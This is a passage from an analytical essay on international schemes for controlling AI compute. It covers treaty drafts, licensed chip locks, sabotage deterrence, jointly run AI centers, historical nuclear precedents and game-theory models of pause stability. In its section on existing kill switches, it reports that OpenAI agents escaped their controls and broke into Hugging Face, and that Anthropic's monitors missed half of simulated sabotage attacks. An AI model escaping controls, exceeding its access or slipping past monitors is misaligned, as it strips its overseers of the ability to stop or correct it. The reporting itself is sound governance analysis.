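The most detailed shutdown scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Its first version was *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A revised version followed in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both versions ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and both enforce the ban in much the same way:

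1. Within 120 days, each member finds every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, and places it in a declared site. It files a register of the chips and updates it at least every 90 days.
2. Large data centers stay where they are and keep their private owners. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into a larger site and use them remotely.
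3. Inspectors monitor the chips continuously, with the help of cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Members give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.
4. If the inspectors cannot establish that the chips are keeping to the rules, the operator must power them off, and the inspectors keep checking that they stay off.
5. A broken or retired chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.
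6. If a member persists in a breach, other members may take action against the chips themselves.

Powering chips off is crude, but checking that a chip is off is much easier than checking what a running chip is computing. MIRI's team doubts that remote monitoring would be secure on current hardware, so it thinks the initial options would be on-site inspectors or keeping the chips off. It estimates that developing on-chip controls that could resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years, if the members were already tracking those chips.

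Gathering the chips would also make it easier for other members to destroy them if a party kept violating the treaty, according to the notes on If Anyone Builds It. The November version changes "destroy" to "disable." MIRI also considered decommissioning all AI chips and the factories that make them, which might mean that a state trying to break out would need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided to keep the chips so people could continue using existing AI.

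The two versions differ most on who gives the orders. In the earlier draft, an international agency oversees the chips under a 15-member council, which decides most questions by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats on it but no vetoes, so other members could outvote the United States or China. A training run may go ahead if the agency neither answers the request nor asks for more time within 30 days.

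The November version starts with a two-member council, the United States and China. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so each country can veto the other's runs by withholding approval.

The November text lists remote deactivation of running chips among the possible tools and lets the council use it when nobody can verify compliance. But the council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the decisions of the technical body that would order a power-off. On a literal reading, China would have to agree before anyone switched off a Chinese data center, and the United States would have the same protection. Remote deactivation would therefore bind the other members but not these two, which matter most.

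### When a member breaks the treaty or leaves

Under the draft on If Anyone Builds It, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain. The council can then vote to inspect the suspected site, and the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, it can recommend "protective actions," which range from cyber sabotage and seizure of chips to military strikes.

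An accused state that used all its allotted time could delay an inspection for about six days, long enough for 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Resident inspectors would notice such a run much sooner at a declared site, but not at a hidden one. The draft lets members skip the earlier steps in an emergency. Members would also agree not to treat a justified strike on their territory as an act of aggression, which would be a difficult commitment for a nuclear power.

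A member may leave on 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After that it can still face protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence. On paper this is the strictest exit rule of any device discussed so far, but the state would still have its chips on the day it gave notice. No lock would stop it from keeping them, so the rule depends on the other members' willingness to use force.

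### Sabotage without an agreed switch

Some strategists think that rival states can already stop each other's AI projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the leading AI powers are already in a position they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centers.

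Aarne and Petrie compare the mutual veto to MAIM and call it "less explosive," both literally and figuratively. A government that withholds licenses can start signing them again the next day, and it is clear who withheld them. Sabotage may destroy equipment for good, and the state responsible may deny it, so the victim could retaliate against the wrong country.

MAIM's advantage is that it doesn't depend on the target's cooperation. A state cannot escape the threat of sabotage by unlocking its chips or refusing to join an agreement, though it can hide, bury or defend its data centers. Its rivals cannot be sure in advance that sabotage will work, and the target cannot be sure which projects will provoke an attack.

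The threats also differ in how believable they are. Bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so a government might doubt that its rival would do it. Refusing to sign a license is easier and safer, which makes the threat more believable, but a government might also do it too often, such as over a tariff or a fishing dispute.

The November version of MIRI's treaty combines elements of the two approaches. The United States and China could each block a shutdown of their own chips, which would leave the other with diplomacy, sanctions and, if those failed, disruption from outside. Between these two countries, the treaty would therefore ultimately depend on something close to MAIM, though inspectors would make a breach much easier to spot.

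### A crisis, day by day

Suppose the United States and China each have a million AI chips. Each government signs 30-day licenses for the other's chips, with renewal dates spread evenly over the month. After a naval clash between the two countries, Washington stops signing. About 33,000 Chinese chips come up for renewal every day, so Beijing notices at once and stops signing a day later.

Both countries then lose 33,000 chips a day. About half have shut down after 15 days, and all of them after a month. The average Chinese chip runs for 15 days after Washington acts and the average American chip for 16, so Washington gains only one day by going first.

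An instant stop command would give each state a much stronger incentive to strike first. Washington could turn off a million chips in a minute, perhaps including those Beijing would use to detect the attack and respond, and each side's fear of this would be a reason to act before the other. Nuclear planners have the same worry about missiles in vulnerable silos, because a government may feel it must fire them before it loses them. A slower shutdown would be safer in a crisis but worse at stopping a breakout.

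Secret cheating would restore the advantage of going first. If China had secretly unlocked a tenth of its chips before both sides stopped signing, it would still have 100,000 running after 30 days, while the United States would have none. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months. The United States would have that long to break its own locks, build new chips or force China to stop.

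Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of the approving states extend the current version of expiring firmware, so that no single state could coerce the others by withholding approval. The same rule could apply to licenses, and it would help in an agreement among five or seven powers. With only two powers, a majority requires both, so each would still have a veto. Letting either one extend licenses alone would remove that veto.

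### Who would lose more

In the same crisis, suppose that a complete shutdown would cost the American economy $10 billion a day and the Chinese economy $2 billion. If the chips shut down at a steady rate over the first month, the United States would lose about $150 billion in that month and China $30 billion. Washington would have more reason to give way, even though the dispute was about ships, not AI.

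The state that depends less on AI therefore has more leverage. In Aarne and Petrie's idea, this gives a lagging state its bargaining power, and it is also why a leading state would resist. The imbalance would grow as the leader moved more of its economy onto AI. Negotiators could try to correct it by making a smaller share of the leader's chips subject to shutdown, but they would have to estimate each side's losses, and both governments would have reason to exaggerate theirs. The leader could also keep a reserve of unlocked chips for emergencies, but its rival would see that as preparation for a breakout.

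A shutdown could do worse harm than financial loss, because a cloud company may run a hospital's diagnostic software, a power grid's forecasts and an AI laboratory's experiments on identical chips in one building. MIRI's notes predict that governments could shut down data centers without much collateral damage, and partly for that reason they don't require operators to build them far from cities. That prediction may have been reasonable for AI as companies used it in 2025, but it becomes less plausible as more essential services come to depend on those data centers.

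Aarne and Petrie would apply the veto to chips used for AI research and spare those that serve users, especially in critical systems. The spared chips would follow a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of restrictions that would let them do everyday work but not develop new models. The baseline might always allow small clusters to run anything and permanently allow models that the authorities had approved. They think this would be very hard to build into early devices. Until devices can do this, governments could put the two kinds of work in separate buildings, although someone would have to make sure that nobody trained models in the exempt ones.

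Armed forces would probably demand an exemption too. Aarne and Petrie note in a footnote that if a country's military relied largely on AI, whoever controlled those AI systems would in effect control the country. A general staff would be very unlikely to accept weapons that stop working when a rival's office doesn't respond. MIRI's treaty allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, but its members would still have to verify that these sites did no dangerous AI work. The November text concedes that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair.

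Even a small gap in these checks would matter under such a low limit. A military site with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. The same site would need about 80 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, so an agreement with a higher limit could leave small military sites alone.

### If someone steals the switch

With a stop command, a hacker who stole the signing key could turn off a country's chips. Under a consent system, the thief could instead sign unlimited licenses and keep the chips running. China would have the most to gain from stealing Washington's key, because that key controls Chinese chips. If China used the key carefully, Washington might not discover that it could no longer stop those chips until it tried.

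To stop chips under a consent system, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or keep the signing office offline until the licenses ran out. The backups and multiple signers that Petrie recommends work against each other, because each full backup is another copy to steal and each signer whose approval is essential is another target for sabotage.

Each government could reduce this risk by splitting its own key into five shares and requiring any three to sign, so that a thief would have to steal three shares and a saboteur would have to destroy three. But if a criminal group knocked out the American signing office during a crisis, Beijing would see only that the renewals had stopped, and it would have to decide whether Washington had stopped them on purpose.

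### Kill switches that exist today

No state has given a rival the power to shut down its data centers. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) describes emergency stops that companies had built for their own systems. OpenAI had revised its procedures after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, so the default is to stop, as it is with an expiring license.

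Anthropic has focused on whether its monitors can detect sabotage. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, repeated ten times, the monitors caught eight attacks every time and missed half of the 40 in every trial. Salesforce sells a product that can halt a single AI agent or, in an emergency, everything running under a customer's account, by blocking the credentials the agents need. It works only on systems whose owner has installed it.

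All of these tools are meant to stop an AI agent that misbehaves, and the company that runs the agent decides when to use them. OpenAI's staff can pause the company's agents and then restart them without asking anyone.

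## A jointly controlled AI computing center

When rivals can switch off each other's data centers, each still owns its chips and can look for a way around the switch. Governments could instead carry out the largest training runs at a center that no state owns alone. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, and its planners had to decide what a joint body should own, where to put its plants and what would happen if a government seized one.

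### Owning the atom

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to study international control of atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power agency, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants started from the idea that each country could develop atomic energy while inspectors checked that nobody made bombs, but they unanimously rejected it.

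Most steps toward a bomb are also steps toward a power plant, so inspectors would have to work out the purpose of a legal plant. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question its staff regardless of rank. The consultants doubted that able people would want a job looking for bad faith. They also pointed out that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

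They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would take over everything intrinsically dangerous:

- all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, through ownership or leases, and the mines and refineries
- the reactors and separation plants that make bomb material, and the stockpiles
- all research on atomic explosives

Countries would keep the rest, including research reactors, medical isotopes and the safer kinds of power plant, under license from the Authority.

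Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognize. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its operators said it was for. The Authority's engineers would also learn through their ordinary work what was going on in each country, and they would know the technology at least as well as anyone trying to deceive them.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a revised plan to the UN on June 14, 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, calls for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Baruch also wanted punishment for violators to be certain and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it.

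### Why Moscow refused

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He proposed instead a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram that month signed by Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow.

The two plans put the steps in opposite order. Under Baruch's, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place. Barnard and colleagues had reassured American readers that the plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and give up its uranium while only the United States had bombs.

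The veto was the other obstacle. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called Baruch's clause on the veto "unrealistic." Gromyko rejected any weakening of the veto, and later rejected the proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts," according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history.

The Soviet Union might have refused even better terms. The American embassy saw no sign that Moscow would abandon its own "gigantic" atomic research project, and a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government was not interested. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. The lagging state in 1946 preferred to catch up, which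 casts some doubt on the expectation that lagging states will press for joint control of AI.

### Plans for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest AI equivalent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and require cloud companies to block larger jobs. Members would later track AI chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out.

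MAGIC would aim to make AI safe before making it more powerful. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop until someone made a breakthrough. The United States and China might lead the project, but any country could join and share its scientific results.

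*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) puts a similar arrangement into legal language. States would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and negotiate the creation of an agency to study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the ban if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. It would therefore be judging its own work and would have an interest in a favorable verdict.

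Other proposals follow Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Members invested in it and voted roughly in proportion to their shares. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the usual models, the Manhattan Project and CERN (the European physics laboratory), because companies will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, while those projects served war and science.

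The philosopher William MacAskill has developed the idea into a plan, which he describes as a work in progress in *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). A small group of democracies would found the project and ban frontier training outside it. Votes would be proportional to shares, and the United States would hold 52 percent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the full text of the plan, attributes most of the benefit to the project's monopoly on AGI development and its check on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. A 52 percent share would weaken that check, because the United States could win any simple-majority vote alone. The project could restrain it only where the charter required more than a simple majority.

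| Plan | Members | Frontier training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state, perhaps led by the United States and China | Illegal above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MacAskill's project | A few democracies at first | Illegal |
| Belfield's allied project | The United States, its allies and companies | Continues at first; other projects join later, and agreements with adversaries come last |
| A "CERN for AI" | Whichever states pay for it | Unrestricted |

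### Why exclusivity matters

If the United States and China each gave a joint center a tenth of their AI chips, they might learn to work together, but both could continue the race with the other nine tenths. Similarly, CERN's members share machines that none of them could easily afford alone, but any of them may build another accelerator. Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from helping to set up a rival satellite organization, Intersputnik, in 1971.

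A center restrains its members only if they also give up frontier work elsewhere, so most of the restraint comes from that ban. The center makes the ban easier to accept because members still get the benefits of advanced AI. It could also make the ban easier to police, as in the 1946 plan, but only if the center had a broader scope than the MAGIC proposal would give it.

The Atomic Development Authority would have owned every dangerous plant, whereas MAGIC would leave ordinary AI chips in commercial data centers and forbid only the largest jobs on them. About 80 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and a lawful site may hold thousands. Inspectors would again have to determine whether a legal site was doing illegal work, which Barnard and colleagues wanted to avoid. To prevent this, the members would have to move nearly all large clusters into the center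 or lock the ones outside. Either step would disrupt far more business than a ban on a few training runs, and neither would find a secret program by itself.

### What would hold the members in

The choice of host country matters most because the host physically controls the center. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. A small host has less use for a seized center than a great power does, but it is also easier to threaten. The 1946 planners of international atomic energy control preferred to spread plants among the major countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, argues that a UN guard could be little more than a token, and that the real protection against seizure would be that other nations had similar plants on their own soil.

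Like resident inspectors, a multinational staff can warn of a takeover but not stop it. If engineers from several countries run every shift, the host would struggle to copy a model or prepare a seizure unnoticed. But some staff will be working for their own intelligence services. Hausenloy and colleagues propose compartmentalizing scientists' work, monitoring their private lives, and barring them from similar work after they leave. Their home governments would have to enforce the last rule, even when those governments wanted to hire them.

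The members could also require the chips to have operating licenses signed by several states, and keep the model's weights encrypted under a key divided among themselves. A host that seized the building would then be unable to use much of what was inside.

A jointly controlled center works only if rivals trust its security hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own security processor for every chip, and the device would shut down if the two processors disagreed. A backdoor in one bloc's processor would then be useless without the other bloc's help. The chip could also sit inside two enclosures, one from each bloc. Duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's price, which seems bearable for such important machines.

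The factory also needs monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc there and taking apart a random sample of the finished devices. Inspectors who examined one device in a thousand would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one altered device if there were 1,000, but a much lower chance if there were only ten. That matters because a thief may need only one altered device to steal a model.

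Control over spare parts constrains a member less. If 5 percent of a site's 100,000 chips failed each year and none were replaced, 95,000 would still work after a year, so withholding chips would barely slow a host that had seized the site. Suppliers would have more leverage if they withheld parts that thousands of chips depend on, such as network switches and cooling pumps, unless the host had quietly built up a stock.

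### The day the host takes the site

Suppose the center has 500,000 chips, each as fast as an H100 and running at 40 percent of peak speed. The host government sends in troops and expels the foreign staff. The center's latest model is stored on site. Any chip licenses last seven days and are staggered, so they have an average of three and a half days left.

| Protection | What the host has that day | What it can do next |
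|---|---|---|
| None | The model, ready to copy and use | Complete a new 10²⁷ FLOP run in 58 days |
| Locked chips | The model, for use on its other chips | Perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the center's chips stop |
| Encrypted weights | No usable model | Complete a new 10²⁷ FLOP run in 58 days |
| Both | No usable model | Perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the center's chips stop |

In every case the host also gets the building, the power supply and whatever its scientists learned there. No lock can remove that knowledge, which could save the host months of failed experiments.

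To train a new model, the host must unlock many chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that to steal the existing model, it may need to break into only one device that holds the decrypted weights. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on one drive. A flaw that would be tolerable in the lock on computing could therefore let the host steal the model if it occurred in the lock on weights.

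A government that seized an AI model with unencrypted weights could use it the same day. In 1946, by contrast, planners of international nuclear control estimated that a government that seized a nuclear plant would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war. Baruch thought it might make its first bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The other members could protect themselves by dividing the center among several countries, as the planners of 1946 intended. With 100,000 chips in each of five countries, a host that seized its own site would need 289 days for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, while the other four together could finish one in about 72 days. Each country could also keep an encrypted copy of every model, so that a seizure would not leave the others without the models.

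But the other four would have to be able to unlock their chips without the fifth. If the key rule required all five signatures, the seizing state could freeze everyone else's chips while it tried to break its own locks. A rule that required only four would prevent this, but it would also remove the vetoes that the United States and China would probably demand. A compromise might let any four members release the locks only after a delay, or only for runs below a fixed size.

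### What shared enrichment prevented

States have jointly owned plants for enriching uranium. Enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or explosive for bombs. In 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the useful form of uranium. Urenco, the company that grew out of the treaty, still runs plants in all three countries. A committee of the three governments oversees the company and must make its decisions unanimously.

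None of the Urenco partners has seized a plant, and the Netherlands and West Germany never acquired nuclear weapons. Urenco deserves only part of the credit, since both countries also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepted international inspectors and relied on the American nuclear umbrella. The partnership never had to restrain a government that badly wanted to leave.

It did not keep its technology secret either. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor of the project in 1972 and took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs, and Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Joint ownership may have made the theft easier by increasing the number of firms and people who handled the designs.

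Urenco later protected its machines better. At its plant in New Mexico, American operators run the centrifuges as "black boxes," without access to the technology inside. A host that seized such a plant could keep the centrifuges spinning, but locked AI chips would stop working when their licenses expired.

Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, shows how little a distant shareholder can do. Iran bought an indirect 10 percent share in the 1970s and lent money for the plant in France. After the 1979 revolution, Iran received no enriched uranium from it, and the two governments argued over the money until 1991. A state that joined an AI center but hosted no site and held no key would be in much the same position.

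An AI center would have a problem with leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to look for ways of getting the same abilities out of smaller models. If those methods leaked, a developer elsewhere could apply them to a large model and make it far more capable. The paper therefore proposes screening research before sharing it, even with member states. That is reasonable for security, but CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, so a "CERN for AI" that screened its research would lose one of the features that made CERN attractive.

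### Objections

The most serious objection is that a single center with the only advanced AI might give whoever controlled it more power than any government has had. *Taking control* (2023) presents MAGIC as a way to bring such systems under democratic oversight, yet the same organization would both build advanced AI and prevent others from developing it illegally. Governments could assign these two jobs to separate bodies and give a third the power to lift the ban. Barnard and colleagues also worried about concentrated power, and proposed centralizing only what security required. That is harder to do with AI, because a general-purpose model is useful for nearly everything.

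A center would also put the most valuable models in one place, but one site is easier to guard than a dozen companies. Belfield noted in 2024 that none of the companies met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A joint center could be much better protected from outsiders. It could do less about its own members' spies, and a commenter on a forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that keeping the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, in a multilateral project. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every state join the ban but admit only some to the most sensitive research. The states left out would have to trust the others' account of what went on inside.

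Research would probably be slower. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many competing groups would make faster progress, including on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction, and mention a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely. For people who want a slower pace, some of this delay is the purpose of the plan, but delaying the safety research needed to lift the ban would be a loss.

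### Shared computing in 2025 and 2026

Existing multinational computing projects are meant to add capacity, and participating governments remain free to train whatever they like elsewhere. The European Union and its partner countries pay for supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which helped fund JUPITER, a machine in Germany that opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip is about as fast as an H100, JUPITER could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for MAGIC's ban, in about 29 hours. The European Commission also announced in 2025 that it would help finance several "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each.

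Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and several partners announced in May 2025, depends on American chips, and its first 200 megawatts are planned for 2026. The US government has some leverage over the project because it can refuse export licenses for more chips. It uses those licenses to control who gets the hardware, but neither the US nor the UAE has promised the other to limit the size of its training runs.

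## Plan A: would locks hold a pause together better than inspections?

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would limit how capable companies' AI systems may become but leave the largest training runs with companies in many countries instead of moving them to a joint AI center. The research group, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, offers the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China would at first register chips and inspect data centers, and only later gain the power to halt each other's chips. Two game-theory models help in judging whether that power would make a pause more stable.

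### A pause until 2040

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the two governments make their deal in 2029, a year before AI companies would otherwise have fully automated their own research. According to ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, they stop developing new models while people keep using existing ones, and most other countries join a consortium by 2030. Developers may then build AI up to the level of top human experts. Development pauses at that level from 2035 to 2040, while researchers work out how to train AI systems that are reliably honest and how to check that they are. Governments then loosen the limits.

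In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) summarizes the pause as one in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, training takes place only in audited clusters, and companies open up their research. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, lists the rules for chips. Factories, buyers and data centers would have to register and admit inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell. The post compares this to American rules for drugs such as Xanax, and guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent.

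The same list includes software on the chips that would "eventually" let either the United States or China halt them at any time. This is close to the mutual veto that Aarne and Petrie describe, and Plan A calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction." Plan A therefore relies on inspections at first and later backs the agreement with locks.

Most treaty proposals also combine the two. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight detailed proposals:

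| Measure | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 |
| Kill switches | 4 of 8 |
| Approval before training | 4 of 8 |
| Firmware licensing | 3 of 8 |

None of the eight includes all three measures that could stop a run, and two include none. Five of the six that include at least one also include inspectors. The count shows which measures treaty designers consider worth listing but not how much weight they give each one, since a passing mention counts as much as a central mechanism.

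### When breaking an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie compare what a state can expect from keeping an agreement with what it can expect from breaking it first. They set the value of the agreement, under which the present balance of power lasts, at 1. Winning an AI race is worth W. Losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that ruins both sides, which happens with probability p if the race resumes. The state that breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability q. Breaking it is a bad bet when

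W × (1 − p) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, the first two factors multiply to 1.35, so the agreement holds as long as q stays below 0.74. A state that gained no head start by cheating would have a q of about 0.5. Other values change the result a good deal:

| Value of winning (W) | Risk of catastrophe (p) | Agreement holds if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
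| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

If the value of winning (W) is 3 and the risk is 10 percent, no agreement holds, because even a cheater without a head start wins half the time. W would be near 1 for a government content with its present position, and between 2 and 10 for one that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise, so their optimism depends on governments that mostly want to keep what they have.

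Aarne and Petrie also give a level of risk above which nobody would break the agreement, however good the odds of winning. They print this condition incorrectly as p > 1/W. Setting q to 1 in the formula above gives p > 1 − 1/W. If winning is worth 1.5, a risk above 33 percent is enough, not 67 percent. The two versions agree at W = 2. Above that, the printed version sets the threshold too low, giving 25 percent instead of 75 percent at W = 4. The error does not affect the 0.74.

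Getting the leading state to sign is harder than keeping it in. Aarne and Petrie say that a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. But with their example values it would not, because staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 times as much to it as joining. It would join only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above 17 percent, or if the other side's concessions made the agreement worth at least 8 percent more to it.

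The paper concedes that it is unrealistic to treat losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on q would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. Cheating would become somewhat more tempting, but not enough to change the overall conclusion.

A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes an estimate for Plan A, apparently the authors' own, that a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of victory. Those odds make cheating a very bad bet. The reader objected that China's real goal might be to slow America down, in which case China would gain by signing and cheating whether or not the covert project succeeded. But China would lose that slowdown if Washington found the project and resumed its own development, so the objection is strongest if China expects never to be caught.

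### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Aarne and Petrie treat q as a fixed number. Gan models how a cheater's prospects change as a pause goes on, using a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both freeze their AI capability but keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. At the start, it gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's published or leaked methods, but it has less left to copy as the gap closes. If it waits until month 12, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits until month 24, only 5.7 months, because it has more chips to close the same gap. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program.

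Gan then gives each outcome a value for each country:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps the pause while the rival races | 0.6 |

If monitoring exposes the cheater within the response window, the rival restarts and both end up racing. A cheater with a 32 percent chance of being caught can expect a payoff of 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as from keeping the pause. So monitoring deters cheating if it has at least a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret program in time.

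As the window shrinks, monitoring must work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, and faster monitoring costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, 1.5 is enough only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. In his example, the window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost the two countries more than the pause was worth to them.

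| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

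Matched safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophe during the pause, from 10 percent to 6.8 percent in Gan's illustration. The pause is then worth slightly more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and willing to give up more to prevent cheating. Gan's example has a 36-month pause, but his model stops applying after month 31.8, because the scheduled restart would then come before a cheater could catch up. This does not mean that the pause would collapse at that point.

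The result depends entirely on the growth of compute. If both countries stopped adding chips as well as freezing development, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months, so the pause would not weaken over time. Koopmanschap and Barten found caps on chip production in only two of the eight proposals.

Gan's dates come from values he chose for illustration, and he writes that no evidence guides the main ones. He also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, though inspections can expose secrets too. According to *Proving the Negative* in War on the Rocks, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year in 1963 to police a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. They disagreed partly because inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. If governments also count lost secrets, Gan's dates move earlier.

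Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the longer race, because the leader restarts after 36 months and is first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. His dates therefore matter most if a state could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage, such as control over the rival's military networks.

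Plan A's final pause would last five years, much longer than any of these examples. The plan would also open up AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. In Gan's model, that would make the pause harder to maintain, since a rival close behind has less ground to cover. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a different model and finds that the temptation to race peaks when two states are nearly level. Open research might compensate by making secret projects easier to recognize, but neither model includes that effect.

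In Aarne and Petrie's formula, a higher risk of catastrophe always makes an agreement more stable. They assume that the other side will race once it detects a breach. In Gan's model, too much risk can make an agreement unstable, because the threat to resume racing is no longer believable. When he uses the risks from his simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Monitoring therefore doesn't deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If governments feared AI that much, they would probably need another response to a breach, such as sanctions or sabotage.

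### Chips ready to race, or rivals still bound

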